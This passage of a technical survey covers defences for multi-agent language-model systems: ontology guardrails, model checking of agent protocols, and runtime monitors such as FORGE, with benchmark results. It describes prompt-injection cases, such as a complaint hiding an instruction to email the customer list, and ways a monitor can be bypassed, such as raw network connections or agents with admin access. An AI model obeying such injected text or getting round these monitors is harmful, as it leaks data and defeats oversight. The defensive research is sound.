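Xiong and colleagues tested the revised ontology on AgentDojo, ASB and AgentDyn. AgentDyn has tools and dependencies that were absent from the training runs. The AgentDojo scores appear to cover the whole benchmark, including the tasks used in the training runs, so ASB and AgentDyn better test how well the ontology transfers. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, then the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The comparison system, DRIFT, combines dynamic rules with isolation of injected instructions.

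| Benchmark and model | No defence | DRIFT | SecureGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 / 27.3 | 57.3 / 2.3 | 58.8 / 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.8-Flash | 87.3 / 2.8 | 65.7 / 0.4 | 61.4 / 0.0 |
| ASB, GPT-4o-mini | 51.7 / 49.1 | 26.5 / 4.7 | 34.8 / 0.0 |
| ASB, Qwen3.8-Flash | 23.7 / 10.5 | 29.3 / 2.3 | 35.3 / 0.0 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 46.7 / 50.0 | 18.3 / 3.1 | 20.0 / 0.0 |
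| AgentDyn, Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.3 / 2.2 | 11.7 / 0.0 | 26.7 / 0.0 |

No attack succeeded against SecureGARD in any of the six settings, and it completed more ordinary tasks than DRIFT in five of them. The other baselines were Tool Filter, which limits the tools an agent can use; Progent, which enforces privilege policies; and CaMeL, which tracks the flow of information. On AgentDyn, CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks.

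SecureGARD looks worthwhile on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, an old and easily misled model. It even raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 37.3% to 61.6%. The result in the last row of the table is much less encouraging. Only 2.2% of attacks succeeded against the undefended Qwen model, and SecureGARD eliminated them but lost nearly two thirds of the ordinary tasks. This is likely because the ontology lacked information about AgentDyn's unfamiliar tools. A company with a fairly robust model and a changing set of tools might reasonably decide not to use SecureGARD.

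The ontology's contribution to this security is also unclear. In 421 of 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini, SecureGARD's software altered suspicious tool output before the model read it. The agent proposed an action in line with the attacker's goal in only 38 runs. The ontology and authority checks rejected or postponed such actions in 13 runs, and at least one such action went ahead in 26, though none achieved the attacker's aim. When Xiong and colleagues switched off the ontology's reasoning about states, attack success rose to 0.21%, or one attack in 477. Switching off the rule that ties actions to the user's goal raised it to 1.7%.

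The shared description of actions mattered far more for usefulness. Without it, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 34.1 percentage points. On ASB, the ontology's contents seem to have mattered more for security as well, since the 24 added statements removed the last successful attacks. All the attacks tested were the benchmarks' standard ones, so the results don't show how well SecureGARD would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

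### Deriving roles and invariants

SecureGARD starts from existing agents and tools. Sterling proposes a method called Ontology-First Agent Design, which instead starts from a human expert's description of the domain. A language model derives the agents' roles and the system's invariants (conditions that must hold in every state) from this description.

The expert builds on Basic Formal Ontology, a set of very general categories that domain ontologies extend. Its "independent continuants" are things that persist, such as a patient. Processes happen to those things, and roles are positions those things hold because of outside circumstances, such as being someone's employee. At the refund company, the central continuant might be the refund request, and the processes would be reading it, deciding on it and paying it.

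To derive the roles, the language model lists the data that each process reads or writes. It groups processes whose data largely overlap and creates one role for each group. An agent in that role sees only the data its group needs. Sterling reports that language models do this well, but in the refund example, the procedure could easily merge deciding and paying into one agent that approves its own payments, because both use the order, the amount and the approval. The merged role would pass the final check, which only tests whether a role touches data that its processes don't need. Sterling recommends narrow roles as good practice, but a company that wants separate agents for deciding and paying should write that down as a policy.

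Invariants come from the policy rules in the ontology and from the preconditions of each process. Checking some of them requires data from several roles. Sterling's example is a patient, David, whose insurer covers three definitive drug tests in 90 days because he has been abstinent for a long time. He has one on March 23, and on March 26 a cheaper screening test detects opioids, which moves him to a tier that allows one definitive test every seven days. A definitive test that day to confirm the result is not covered, because his last one was three days earlier. A billing agent that still has the old tier would treat it as covered. To catch the error, a component needs the lab order, the claim history and the current tier together.

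Sterling has used the method in seven domains. For the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, an ontology with twelve processes led to nine invariants and four agents. Sterling invented the method, and these demonstrations don't compare its agents with agents designed another way. The system will enforce a badly written invariant as strictly as a good one, so the invariants need to be reviewed. Sterling suggests following the patient or vulnerability through its life cycle and checking at each step whether the invariants block everything that should be impossible.

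### An ontology in the prompt

Some systems use an ontology mainly as text for the model to read. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a commercial platform with three layers. The role layer covers how the holder of each job makes decisions and what they may approve. The domain layer defines the industry's concepts, measures and regulations, and the interaction layer covers handovers, approval chains and escalation. For the refund company, these layers would hold, in order, the approver's authority, the definition of a payout and the route from payer to approver.

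The experiment used 50 tasks from five industries, including Vietnamese banking and insurance. The researchers ran each task three times under four conditions with three models, for a total of 1,800 runs. One condition gave the model no background, another gave it plain paragraphs from the ontology's source documents, and a third gave it the structured ontology. The fourth added a quality judge that could flag an answer but not change it.

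With Claude Sonnet 4, the average score was 0.58 with no background, 0.77 with the ontology and 0.83 with the plain paragraphs. The paragraphs and the ontology did not differ statistically significantly on any of the four measures. With a smaller model, Gemma 4, the ontology did significantly better at keeping the agent in its role. The ontology helped most where the model probably knew least, raising scores by 0.28 to 0.29 in the Vietnamese industries and by an average of 0.12 in the others. It sometimes lowered scores on familiar topics, such as a question about a well-known card-security standard, where the score fell from 1.00 to 0.42.

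I treat those numbers with some caution because the correct answers came from the same documents as the background material, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the scoring. Still, they give me no reason to prefer an ontology over good plain text if the only purpose is to inform the model.

 

Telling the payer that store credit is a payout makes a mistake less likely but doesn't prevent one. The platform does restrict agents by hiding irrelevant tools from each one, so a payer without `grant_credit` cannot issue credit. Tuan and Sanyal also propose checking the model's answers against the ontology, but they have not built this.

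*Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies* (Monti, Kutz and colleagues, 2024) sketches how such a check could work. A program translates the model's answer into logic and adds it to the ontology, and a reasoner tests whether the result is consistent. Suppose the payer writes that credit c4 is store credit and not a payout. This contradicts the subclass statement that every store credit is a payout, so the program finds the smallest set of clashing statements and returns it to the model in English as an objection. The paper proposes this method but reports no experiments. The method relies on an accurate translation and on the model responding sensibly to the objection, which does not itself block any action.

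### When a plain dictionary is enough

The table of tools above is close to a typed dictionary, which is a lookup table whose entries have fixed fields. Adding a "payout" column would be enough to enforce the $500 rule without an ontology. Much of SecureGARD's check could also run on ordinary tables, because it looks up requirements and subtracts verified facts. An ontology is worth the extra work only if it offers something these tables don't.

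Inheritance is part of the answer, but ordinary programming languages have that too. A description logic reasoner can also work out the hierarchy from definitions:

```
Payout ≡ Action ⊓ ∃transfersValueTo.Customer
```

An ontology can define a payout as any action that transfers value to a customer. If a developer describes a new gift-card tool as transferring value to a customer, the reasoner will classify it as a payout even if nobody thought of the refund policy. With a dictionary, someone has to remember to mark the tool as a payout. The developer still has to describe the tool correctly.

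Classical agents have used inheritance in a similar way. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* reviews extensions of AgentSpeak in which a plan for a general event also applies to more specific kinds of that event. A plan for "payout requested" would then also handle "store credit requested". These extensions can also check that a new belief is consistent with the ontology before the agent adopts it.

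Consistency checking can catch mistakes in the definitions. Suppose the company declares that no internal transfer is a payout, and a developer later lists store credit under both. The reasoner will report that the class StoreCredit can have no members, whereas a dictionary might keep only the last entry. But a reasoner finds only contradictions, so it would not detect that a developer had left store credit out of the payouts. It also needs statements that can conflict, such as declarations that two classes are disjoint. The belief-desire-intention ontology has 547 axioms, but only five declare classes disjoint.

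A shared vocabulary matters most when the agents have different owners. *The Ontology for Agents, Systems and Integration of Services* (Bella, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) describes OASIS, an ontology in which each agent publishes the operations it can perform, the data they need and the results they produce. A program can compare a request with that description before engaging the agent, and further conditions can restrict how agents interact. The refund company could use OASIS to deal with a courier's claims agent without writing a special interface.

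The belief-desire-intention ontology extends the shared vocabulary to mental states, with 22 classes and 71 relations. An auditor could use it to ask which belief supported the payer's intention to pay. For a language-model agent, however, the recorded beliefs would probably come from text the model generated, which may not reflect how it reached its decision. In nine reasoning tests with GPT-4o, the ontology helped the model find inconsistencies it had otherwise missed in two and did not change its conclusions in the other seven. One of the extra inconsistencies was buying water filters while at work, which is not necessarily a contradiction because people can buy them online.

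For a company with three tools and one rule, the dictionary is probably the better choice because it is shorter and any programmer can read it. An ontology becomes more worthwhile when many people add tools, many rules share the same classes, or outside agents need the same terms. There is little direct evidence on this choice. Xiong and colleagues' experiment removed the shared description of actions entirely, so it doesn't show how well a dictionary would have worked instead.

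### The cost and quality of building one

Building an ontology by hand requires a domain expert and usually someone who knows the formal language, and longer policies take more work. Language models could reduce this work. *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text* (Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne, 2026) tested this on two synthetic life insurance contracts of about 2,000 words each. It compared direct generation by one model with a team of four agents that wrote requirements and a plan before writing any code.

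They measured the results with competency questions, which should be answerable from a finished ontology. A language model drew 161 from one contract and 149 from the other. Another program then tried to answer them both by formal query and by a looser method that retrieves related parts of the ontology and summarises them in English.

| Contract and test | Direct generation | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
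| Equivita, formal query | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| Sentinel, formal query | 40.3% | 43.8% |
| Equivita, retrieval | 59.9% | 71.1% |
| Sentinel, retrieval | 44.5% | 55.1% |

The formal-query scores are more relevant for a guardrail, because a rule engine can't infer the intended meaning of a badly connected definition. These scores are probably somewhat too low, since the judge sometimes rejected a correct answer for giving a policy number where the expected answer was "the Policy". Even so, an ontology that fails close to 40% of its test questions should not be used to decide which payments need approval.

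Redundancy was the most persistent fault. On a scale of one to five, where higher scores meant less duplication, the four-agent method scored only 2.4 on one contract and 1.8 on the other. The models kept creating slightly different versions of existing classes. At the refund company, this could produce "Refund", "CustomerRefund" and "RefundPayment" as three unrelated classes, with the approval rule attached to only one. The rule would then not apply to refunds recorded under the other two.

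Repair was unreliable too. Some ontologies needed up to about 50 rounds of correction for a minor syntax error. In other cases the model kept adding commas and semicolons until someone stopped the run. Talukder and colleagues attribute the four-agent method's better structure to its planning stage, not to these repairs. They ran each configuration once. They used a model of roughly 30 billion parameters because banks and law firms may want to run models on their own machines. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do better, but this study doesn't show by how much. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) still lists autonomous ontology construction as an open challenge.

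Sterling reads the research as showing that language models still create worse ontologies than experts do, although they can outdo novices and are good at reasoning over existing ones. This is a reason to have people write the core definitions and let models suggest additions, as SecureGARD does. The refund company could also keep a list of competency questions, such as "Does the $500 rule cover store credit?", and run them again whenever someone changes a definition or adds a tool.

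## Proving properties of a multi-agent system before it runs

Model checking is one way to look for rule violations before any agent starts work. A person describes the system as a set of states and the moves between them, and a program examines every state the system can reach. If one of those states breaks a rule, the program returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of moves that leads to that state. If none does, the program has proved that the system, as described, obeys the rule.

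### The refund team as a set of states

Take a single request for an $800 refund and three very simple agents:

| Agent | Its states | Its moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | waiting, submitted | Submits the request |
| Approver | undecided, approved, refused | Approves or refuses a submitted request; can withdraw an approval until the payer has paid |
| Payer | idle, checked, paid | Checks that there is an approval, then pays |

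A joint state gives the state of all three agents at once. There are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, but the team can reach only eight of them from the start. These are all the moves, with the agents in the order reader, approver, payer:

```
waiting,   undecided, idle    → submitted, undecided, idle     reader submits
submitted, undecided, idle    → submitted, approved,  idle     approver approves
submitted, undecided, idle    → submitted, refused,   idle     approver refuses
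submitted, approved,  idle    → submitted, approved,  checked  payer checks
submitted, approved,  idle    → submitted, refused,   idle     approver withdraws
submitted, approved,  checked → submitted, approved,  paid     payer pays
submitted, approved,  checked → submitted, refused,   checked  approver withdraws
submitted, refused,   checked → submitted, refused,   paid     payer pays
```

"No payment without approval" becomes the invariant that whenever the payer's state is "paid", the approver's state is "approved". The last line breaks it. In the counterexample, the reader submits, the approver approves, the payer checks, the approver withdraws, and the payer pays. Each agent follows its instructions, and the fault is only in the order in which they act. The company could run a thousand tests without a withdrawal happening between the check and the payment.

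The temporal formula "always (LargePayment → once Approved)" is true of this run because an approval existed at one point. The invariant is stricter because it requires the approval to be in force at the time of payment. Someone at the company has to decide which condition the policy means.

One repair is to merge the check and the payment into a single step that no other agent can interrupt. This removes the state "checked" and leaves five reachable joint states, none of which breaks the invariant. In a real system, the payer might hold a lock on the request while it checks and pays, so that the approver can't change the decision in between. But locks can cause deadlock, in which agents wait for each other forever.

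### How the states multiply

Ten agents with ten states each have up to 10^10 joint states. At ten bytes per state, a list of them would fill 100 gigabytes, and an eleventh agent would raise that to a terabyte. Messages waiting in queues multiply the number further. This growth is called state explosion. The reachable states are often far fewer, as in the refund example, but the checker has to explore the system to count them.

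The number of possible moves also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of n agents can choose among m actions, the system can move in up to m^n ways from a single state. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems for language-model agents handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies they reviewed applied model checking to tasks at the scale of real software engineering, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions.

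People can shrink a model by leaving out whatever the rule doesn't depend on. The refund model, for example, only needs to record whether an amount is over $500. They can also replace an agent with a guarantee about its outward behaviour, such as "replies within five steps".

In *Model Checking Ontology-Driven Reasoning Agents using Strategy and Abstraction*, Rakib and Faruqui use such promises to verify a classical team whose agents reason from an ontology. Their tool, TOVRBA, translates the ontology into if-then rules. A statement such as StoreCredit ⊑ Payout would become "if x is store credit, then x is a payout". Each fully modelled agent has a set of rules and a memory of facts. At each step it applies a rule, copies a message from another agent into its memory, or does nothing. An existing model checker, Maude, then explores what the team can do.

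The main example is a home-care system. Sensors send a patient's blood pressure and heart rate to a computer in the home, which works out an alarm level and passes it to a central planner. The planner alerts a doctor, a nurse, a relative or an emergency operator, depending on the alarm and who is available. The model includes the full rules of the home computers and the planner, but represents the sensors and the people only by guarantees about response times.

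The checker proved, for example, that a patient's readings lead to a "medium" alarm in seven steps and three messages. It also proved that if the doctor and nurse are both busy, the emergency operator is notified within three steps. The proofs took 72 seconds for one patient, 165 for two and 842 for three, so proof time can grow quickly as patients are added. When Rakib and Faruqui set a step limit lower than the system needs, the checker found a counterexample in 0.2 seconds or less, because it can stop at the first violation, whereas a proof requires it to examine every possibility.

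Fixing the order in which an agent applies its rules also helped, because it leaves the checker fewer alternatives to explore. On an artificial reasoning problem with one agent, an earlier approach without a fixed order could handle 128 starting facts, while TOVRBA handled 2,048. The proofs still depend on the promises being true. If a nurse takes longer to reply than the model assumes, the proven response time may not hold.

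### What a group of agents can force

So far the question has been what can happen. A company may also want to know who can make it happen. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) asks whether a group of agents, called a coalition, has a strategy that secures an outcome whatever the other agents do. Here is an example:

```
⟨⟨reader, payer⟩⟩ F unapprovedPayment
```

F means "eventually", so the formula means that the reader and the payer together have a strategy that ensures an unapproved payment eventually goes out, whatever the approver does. The company wants this to be false, and it is false even in the faulty eight-state model, because the approver can leave the request undecided, and then the payer never gets past its check.

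If the approver replaces the reader in the coalition, the formula becomes true once the reader has submitted the request. The approver approves, waits for the payer to check, and then withdraws the approval, after which the payer pays. The approver and payer can therefore send the money while the record shows a refusal.

*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) lists electronic voting protocols, autonomous submarines and smart contracts among the systems that people have verified with ATL and a close relative. It also extends the logic with operators that grant actions to agents or take them away. Before giving the payer a new payment tool, the refund company could use these operators to check whether the tool would let the payer break the rule.

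The cost of checking an ATL formula depends on what the agents see and remember. Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, summarises the results:

| What each agent sees | What it remembers | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | Nothing, or everything | Polynomial time |
| Part of the state | Nothing | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Part of the state | Everything | Undecidable |

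A polynomial-time check can still be slow, because the time is polynomial in the size of the model, and the model may already have 10^10 states. The check still takes polynomial time with Galimullin and colleagues' operators for granting and removing actions when agents see the whole state.

Partial sight makes the problem harder because an agent must act the same way in any two states it can't tell apart, so the checker can't choose the best move for each state separately. The class Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it could also get instant answers to questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Unless P equals NP, which remains an open question, no polynomial-time method exists for the partial-sight case.

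With partial sight and full memory, no program can answer every such question correctly. Researchers had cited this result for years on the strength of unpublished work. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, supplied a formal proof. They show how to turn any Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape, into a game with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 try to keep the game out of an error state forever:

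```
⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok
```

Here G means "always". The third agent's choices split the game into many histories, and different histories represent different cells of the machine's tape. Agent 1 can't tell some pairs of neighbouring histories apart, and agent 2 can't tell other pairs apart. Because each agent must act identically in histories that look the same to it, a correct move in one history forces the matching move in its neighbour. The two agents therefore have to reproduce the machine's computation step by step, and they can avoid the error state forever exactly when the machine never halts. Since no program can determine for every machine whether it halts, no program can decide this formula for every game.

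The refund agents come close to this case. The payer doesn't see the customer's email, and a language-model agent usually keeps its conversation so far. A model that can read only a fixed amount of text has finite memory, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to it, but there are far too many possible texts for a checker to go through.

Approximations can still give useful answers. One assumes that the agents see everything. If the reader and payer can't force an unapproved payment even then, they can't do it with less information. If they can, the result doesn't show whether they could with the information they actually have. Another approximation limits how much the agents remember. Any strategy the checker finds also works in the original system, but the checker might miss strategies that need more memory.

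Malvone also describes "natural strategies", which are short ordered lists of rules such as "if I know there is an approval, pay; otherwise wait". Checking whether a coalition has a natural strategy is decidable even when agents see only part of the system's state. In *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, Ferrando and Malvone (2022) check the parts of a model in which agents see everything and leave the rest to monitors during execution. Their procedure always returns a result, but it may be "inconclusive".

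The company's main rule can be checked without these approximations. It requires that no unapproved payment goes out whatever *all* the agents do, so the checker explores every possible move instead of searching for a strategy, and what the agents see or remember makes no difference. Whether the rule holds is decidable for any finite model, although state explosion may still make the check impractical.

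### Agents that may choose anything

In the home-care system, the formal model contains the main agents' actual rules, so the proof covers their reasoning. Nobody can write down such rules for a language model, so the usual solution is to assume in the formal model that the agent can do anything its tools allow, at any time.

This means the payer may propose a payment before checking anything. If proposals go straight to the bank, the checker finds a one-move counterexample in which the payer pays. If the model instead includes payment software that refuses any proposal without a current approval, no choice by the payer can break the rule. The proof holds even if the payer is careless or manipulated, or if the company replaces the language model.

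The approver gets the same freedom, so the proof covers the protocol around the agents but not their judgment. An approver that approves every request satisfies "no payment without approval" just as well as a careful one does.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) builds this separation into a programming language called ZipperGen. The developer writes one global workflow that specifies who sends what to whom and who makes each decision. Calls to language models, tools and people appear in it only as functions that return a value of the right type. ZipperGen then generates a separate program for each agent, adding messages by which the deciding agent tells the others which branch it chose. Bollig and colleagues prove that these programs cannot deadlock, and checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every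 step. The guarantee still applies when a language model writes the workflow while the system runs.

However, a workflow that is free from deadlock can still be inappropriate. In the paper's introductory example, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and to an executor, who may carry it out before the review ends. If the refund company copied that arrangement, it could pay a refund before the approver had read the request. The developer can instead write the workflow so that payment comes after approval, and ZipperGen preserves that order in the separate programs.

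### Checking the workflow graph

Many developers already write an agent system as a graph of steps, which a program can inspect without exploring every joint state. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that extracts such graphs from four common frameworks and checks them against rules about order, such as "a person must review the request before this action". The tool takes less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 steps. Dantas and colleagues tested it on 18 workflows and report that 55% failed a rule that required human approval. A check like this would find a route to the payment tool that bypasses the approver, but it can't cover steps that an agent invents while working.

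Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, look for known kinds of mistakes instead. They collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks and judged 783 of them to be faults in the workflow itself. About three quarters of these faults could not be seen from the arrangement of steps alone. For example, two agents may write to the same shared field at once, so that one result silently overwrites the other. Whether this happens depends on how the field combines simultaneous writes, so their tool, APSIS, also records that kind of information.

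On 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, 91% of APSIS's warnings were right, and it found 84% of the faults. It took 0.7 seconds per workflow and also found 36 previously unknown faults in real workflows. That makes it a good routine test, but a pass means only that APSIS found none of the patterns in the catalogue, and it missed about one in six faults of the kinds it was designed to find.

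### Repairing a protocol with counterexamples

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, use full model checking on language-model agents and feed the counterexamples back to a model that repairs the protocol. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the locks they share and the channels through which they can send messages.
2. It writes a step-by-step protocol for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that a program translates into the specification language TLA+. Where an agent has to decide something, the protocol contains an "either/or".
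3. The model checker TLC explores every branch of every decision, in every order in which the agents might act, with a limit on how many messages can wait in each channel.
4. If TLC finds a fault, the language model receives the counterexample and revises the protocol, and TLC checks it again.
5. Each agent receives its part of the final protocol in its prompt. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any use of an undeclared channel or lock.

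TLC checks that the agents can't deadlock, that no two hold the same lock, and that no locks or unread messages remain at the end. It doesn't check that the agents ever finish, because a reviewer is allowed to keep rejecting work.

In one of their hardest tasks, seven agents write a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The data analyst handled one request from each researcher and then stopped. When the reviewer told one researcher to revise, that researcher sent the analyst a new request, which the analyst would never read. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. The refund team would have the same problem if the approver stopped after one decision and the reader then submitted a corrected amount. In the repaired protocol, the analyst keeps accepting requests until every researcher has finished. After one more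 repair, TLC explored 7.7 million states without finding a fault.

Xia and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write protocols for 48 tasks. Thirty passed at the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Only 4 of the 16 hard tasks passed at the first attempt, compared with 14 of the 16 easy ones. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. TLC took less than a minute to check each final protocol, and usually less than a second, so state explosion was manageable for teams of up to seven agents.

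They then ran the tasks 3,456 times with two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, under four arrangements and with up to two injected faults. These are the results for GPT-5 mini. In a livelock, agents stay busy but make no progress.

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompt, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
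| Protocol in the prompt, without the monitor's channel and lock checks | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator that controls all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room with no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator prevented the most deadlocks but could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so many of its runs stalled near the end. The mediator might still be the better choice for a company whose agents move money, because an unfinished refund is easier to correct than a wrong one.

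The table doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because the agents in the second row also received the verified protocol. To isolate it, Xia and colleagues ran a separate experiment on 15 tasks, keeping the monitor and comparing protocols that had passed TLC with versions that had failed. Verification cut deadlocks and livelocks from 31.1% of runs to 14.1%, and raised average completion from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was largest when they injected faults, which makes sense because retries tend to produce the unusual sequences that a designer overlooks.

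The proof covers only the model that TLC checks. Five of the 29 repair attempts were made because TLC ran out of time, and they lowered the limit on waiting messages or simplified how agents retry. A simplified protocol may pass the check but omit behaviour that the real task needs. Verification also improved results less consistently on these tasks.

Agents with a protocol proved free of deadlock still got stuck in 8.8% of runs. The proof assumes that they carry out the steps in the stated order, but that order is only an instruction in the prompt. The monitor checks whether a channel or lock exists and whether the agent may use it, but not whether the agent is using it in the right order. An agent that skips a step can therefore bring back a deadlock that TLC had ruled out. Xia and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's position in its protocol as it runs, so that the monitor could reject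 out-of-order steps.

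## Checking each action before it takes effect

In the refund model, the payer could not break the approval rule once the payment software rejected every proposal without a current approval. A runtime monitor is software of this kind. While the agents work, it checks each proposed action against formal rules, taking into account what has already happened, so it doesn't need a model of everything the agents might do.

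### One refund allowed, one blocked

The monitor follows the loop described earlier, holding each proposed action while it checks the facts against the rules. Suppose the payer proposes the same $800 refund in two runs:

| Step | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier events | The customer asks for $800, the reader files the request, and the approver approves $800 on order 17 | The customer asks for $800 and adds "this refund is already approved", and the reader copies the remark into its note to the payer |
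| Proposed call | `refund_card(17, 80000)` | `refund_card(17, 80000)` |
| Facts about the call | A payout of $800 on order 17, proposed by the payer | The same |
| Facts from the history | The approver's account approved $800 on order 17 | No approval from the approver's account |
| Rules | HasApproval holds, so no denial follows | Deny holds |
| Result | The software sends the refund | The software holds the refund and returns a reason |

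The two calls are identical, so a check that read only the call could not tell them apart.

A useful reason would be "Order 17 has no approval for $800. Ask the approver for a decision." If the payer received only a failure notice, it might repeat the call or try store credit instead.

If the approval database is down, the payer may be unable, through no fault of its own, to show that an approval exists. Xiao and colleagues therefore divide each of their rules into an assumption about the environment, such as "the approval service returns valid information", and a guarantee that the agent must keep. Their monitor blocks the action if either fails and records which one, so the company knows whether to repair the database or investigate the agent.

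When agents run on different machines, the payer may propose the refund before the approver's decision reaches the monitor. FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built for their Datalog rules, numbers the updates to its record and delays the verdict until it has received all the updates that led to the action.

### What the guarantee depends on

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it. This guarantee depends on the software and people around the language model, but not on the model itself.

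The monitor has to intercept every relevant action. FORGE wraps the functions that several agent frameworks use to run tools, as well as two common Python libraries for web requests. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses these wrappers. If the payer can run arbitrary code and holds the bank password, it could pay a customer without using the payment tool. FORGE can add a credential to a web request after allowing it, so the company needn't give the payer the password.

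The facts used in the check have to be true. FORGE's policy engine verifies each agent's certificate or access token itself, so an agent can't pass as the approver just by signing a message "approver". The facts must also stay true until the action runs, so the company again needs a lock that stops the approver from withdrawing approval between the check and the payment.

A policy needs checking to make sure it matches what the company wants. In the airline policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for FORGE, an agent needs the customer's confirmation before it changes a reservation, but the confirmation can come anywhere earlier in the conversation and be about any reservation, so one "yes" can cover several changes. *Soteria* (2026), which combines verified plans with runtime enforcement, reports that writing policies took only a few hours for each of three sets of tasks, mostly spent reading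 the policy and checking generated rules. Its developers still found wrong and missing rules when they audited the results.

Finally, the agents must not be able to alter the monitor. Palumbo and colleagues exclude any policy that lets an agent change the rules or the monitor's process. A company that gives a coding agent administrator access to the server running the monitor loses the guarantee, even if every rule is correct.

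### FORGE and its graph of influences

FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph. It draws an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. It works out the order of events from three facts: each agent's own events happen in sequence, a message comes before anything its recipient does after reading it, and a tool call comes before its result. Leslie Lamport introduced this "happens-before" relation for networks of computers in 1978.

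The main example in the paper is a rule against sending out data that depends on both untrusted and secret input:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Suppose a complaint contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. The reader opens the complaint (e1), opens the customer list (e2) and proposes the email (e3). In the graph, e3 depends on both earlier events. The first rule marks e1 as tainted, and the second passes the mark on to e3. The next two rules do the same for the secret in e2. The email is going outside and carries both marks, so the last rule denies it. If the reader had passed the material to the payer and the payer had proposed the email, the rules would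 have followed one more arrow and still denied it.

The rule doesn't depend on the email's wording, so the attacker gains nothing by having the agent paraphrase or encode the list. But the rule also blocks harmless messages. Any reply to a customer goes outside the company and depends on the customer's untrusted message. If the reader has also opened an order record that the company classes as secret, the rule will block an ordinary answer about a delivery date. The company would have to exempt the customer's own order or use a more precise rule.

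The graph is a partial order, so some pairs of events have no order. A single log puts all events in one sequence, even unrelated ones. Suppose the company has two readers. Reader A opens the malicious complaint at 9:00, and at 9:01 reader B emails confidential refund totals to the company's outside accountant. A log-based rule against sending secrets after untrusted input would block B's email, although B never saw the complaint. Applying the rule to each agent separately would allow the email, but it would also miss an attack in which A forwarded the complaint's instructions to B. Applying the rule to the graph would block the email only if A had forwarded the instructions, because only then would there be a path from the complaint to the email.

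Dependencies can also show whether a check covered the latest changes. In a trial with the coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor, FORGE blocked the agent from publishing code until a security scan had passed. A scan counted for an edit only if the edit was in the scan's history, so the agent couldn't scan the code, edit it, and then publish it without a new scan. The refund company could likewise require each approval to depend on the latest version of the request, so that an approval for $600 wouldn't cover a later correction to $800.

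### FORGE's test results

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on four sets of tasks. In the first, an agent with access to secret files summarised a document containing hidden instructions. The second used MALADE, a system of five kinds of agent that assess the effects of drugs. Its agents needed a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. The third was τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations under a written policy. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that a run succeeds only if the final database is correct and the conversation meets the task's stated requirements. The fourth was AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions also used for SecureGARD.

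Each arrow in the table goes from the result without FORGE to the result with it:

| Test and models | Attacks or violations | Tasks completed | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret files, GPT-4.1 mini | 5 of 5 attacks → 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 5.3 s → 7.6–11.1 s |
| MALADE, GPT-4.1 | 40 violations → 0 | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 59.4 s → 67.3 s |
| τ²-bench airline, three models | FORGE blocked 93 calls | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 s → 70.7 s |
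| τ²-bench retail, three models | FORGE blocked 153 calls | 86.3% → 87.4% | 63.8 s → 63.6 s |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% of attacks → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 s → 7.7 s |

The three models tested on τ²-bench were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The check itself took a median of 0.7 milliseconds on that benchmark, measured from the agent's side with 32 agents running at once. In the other tests, most of the extra time came from agents retrying after a refusal.

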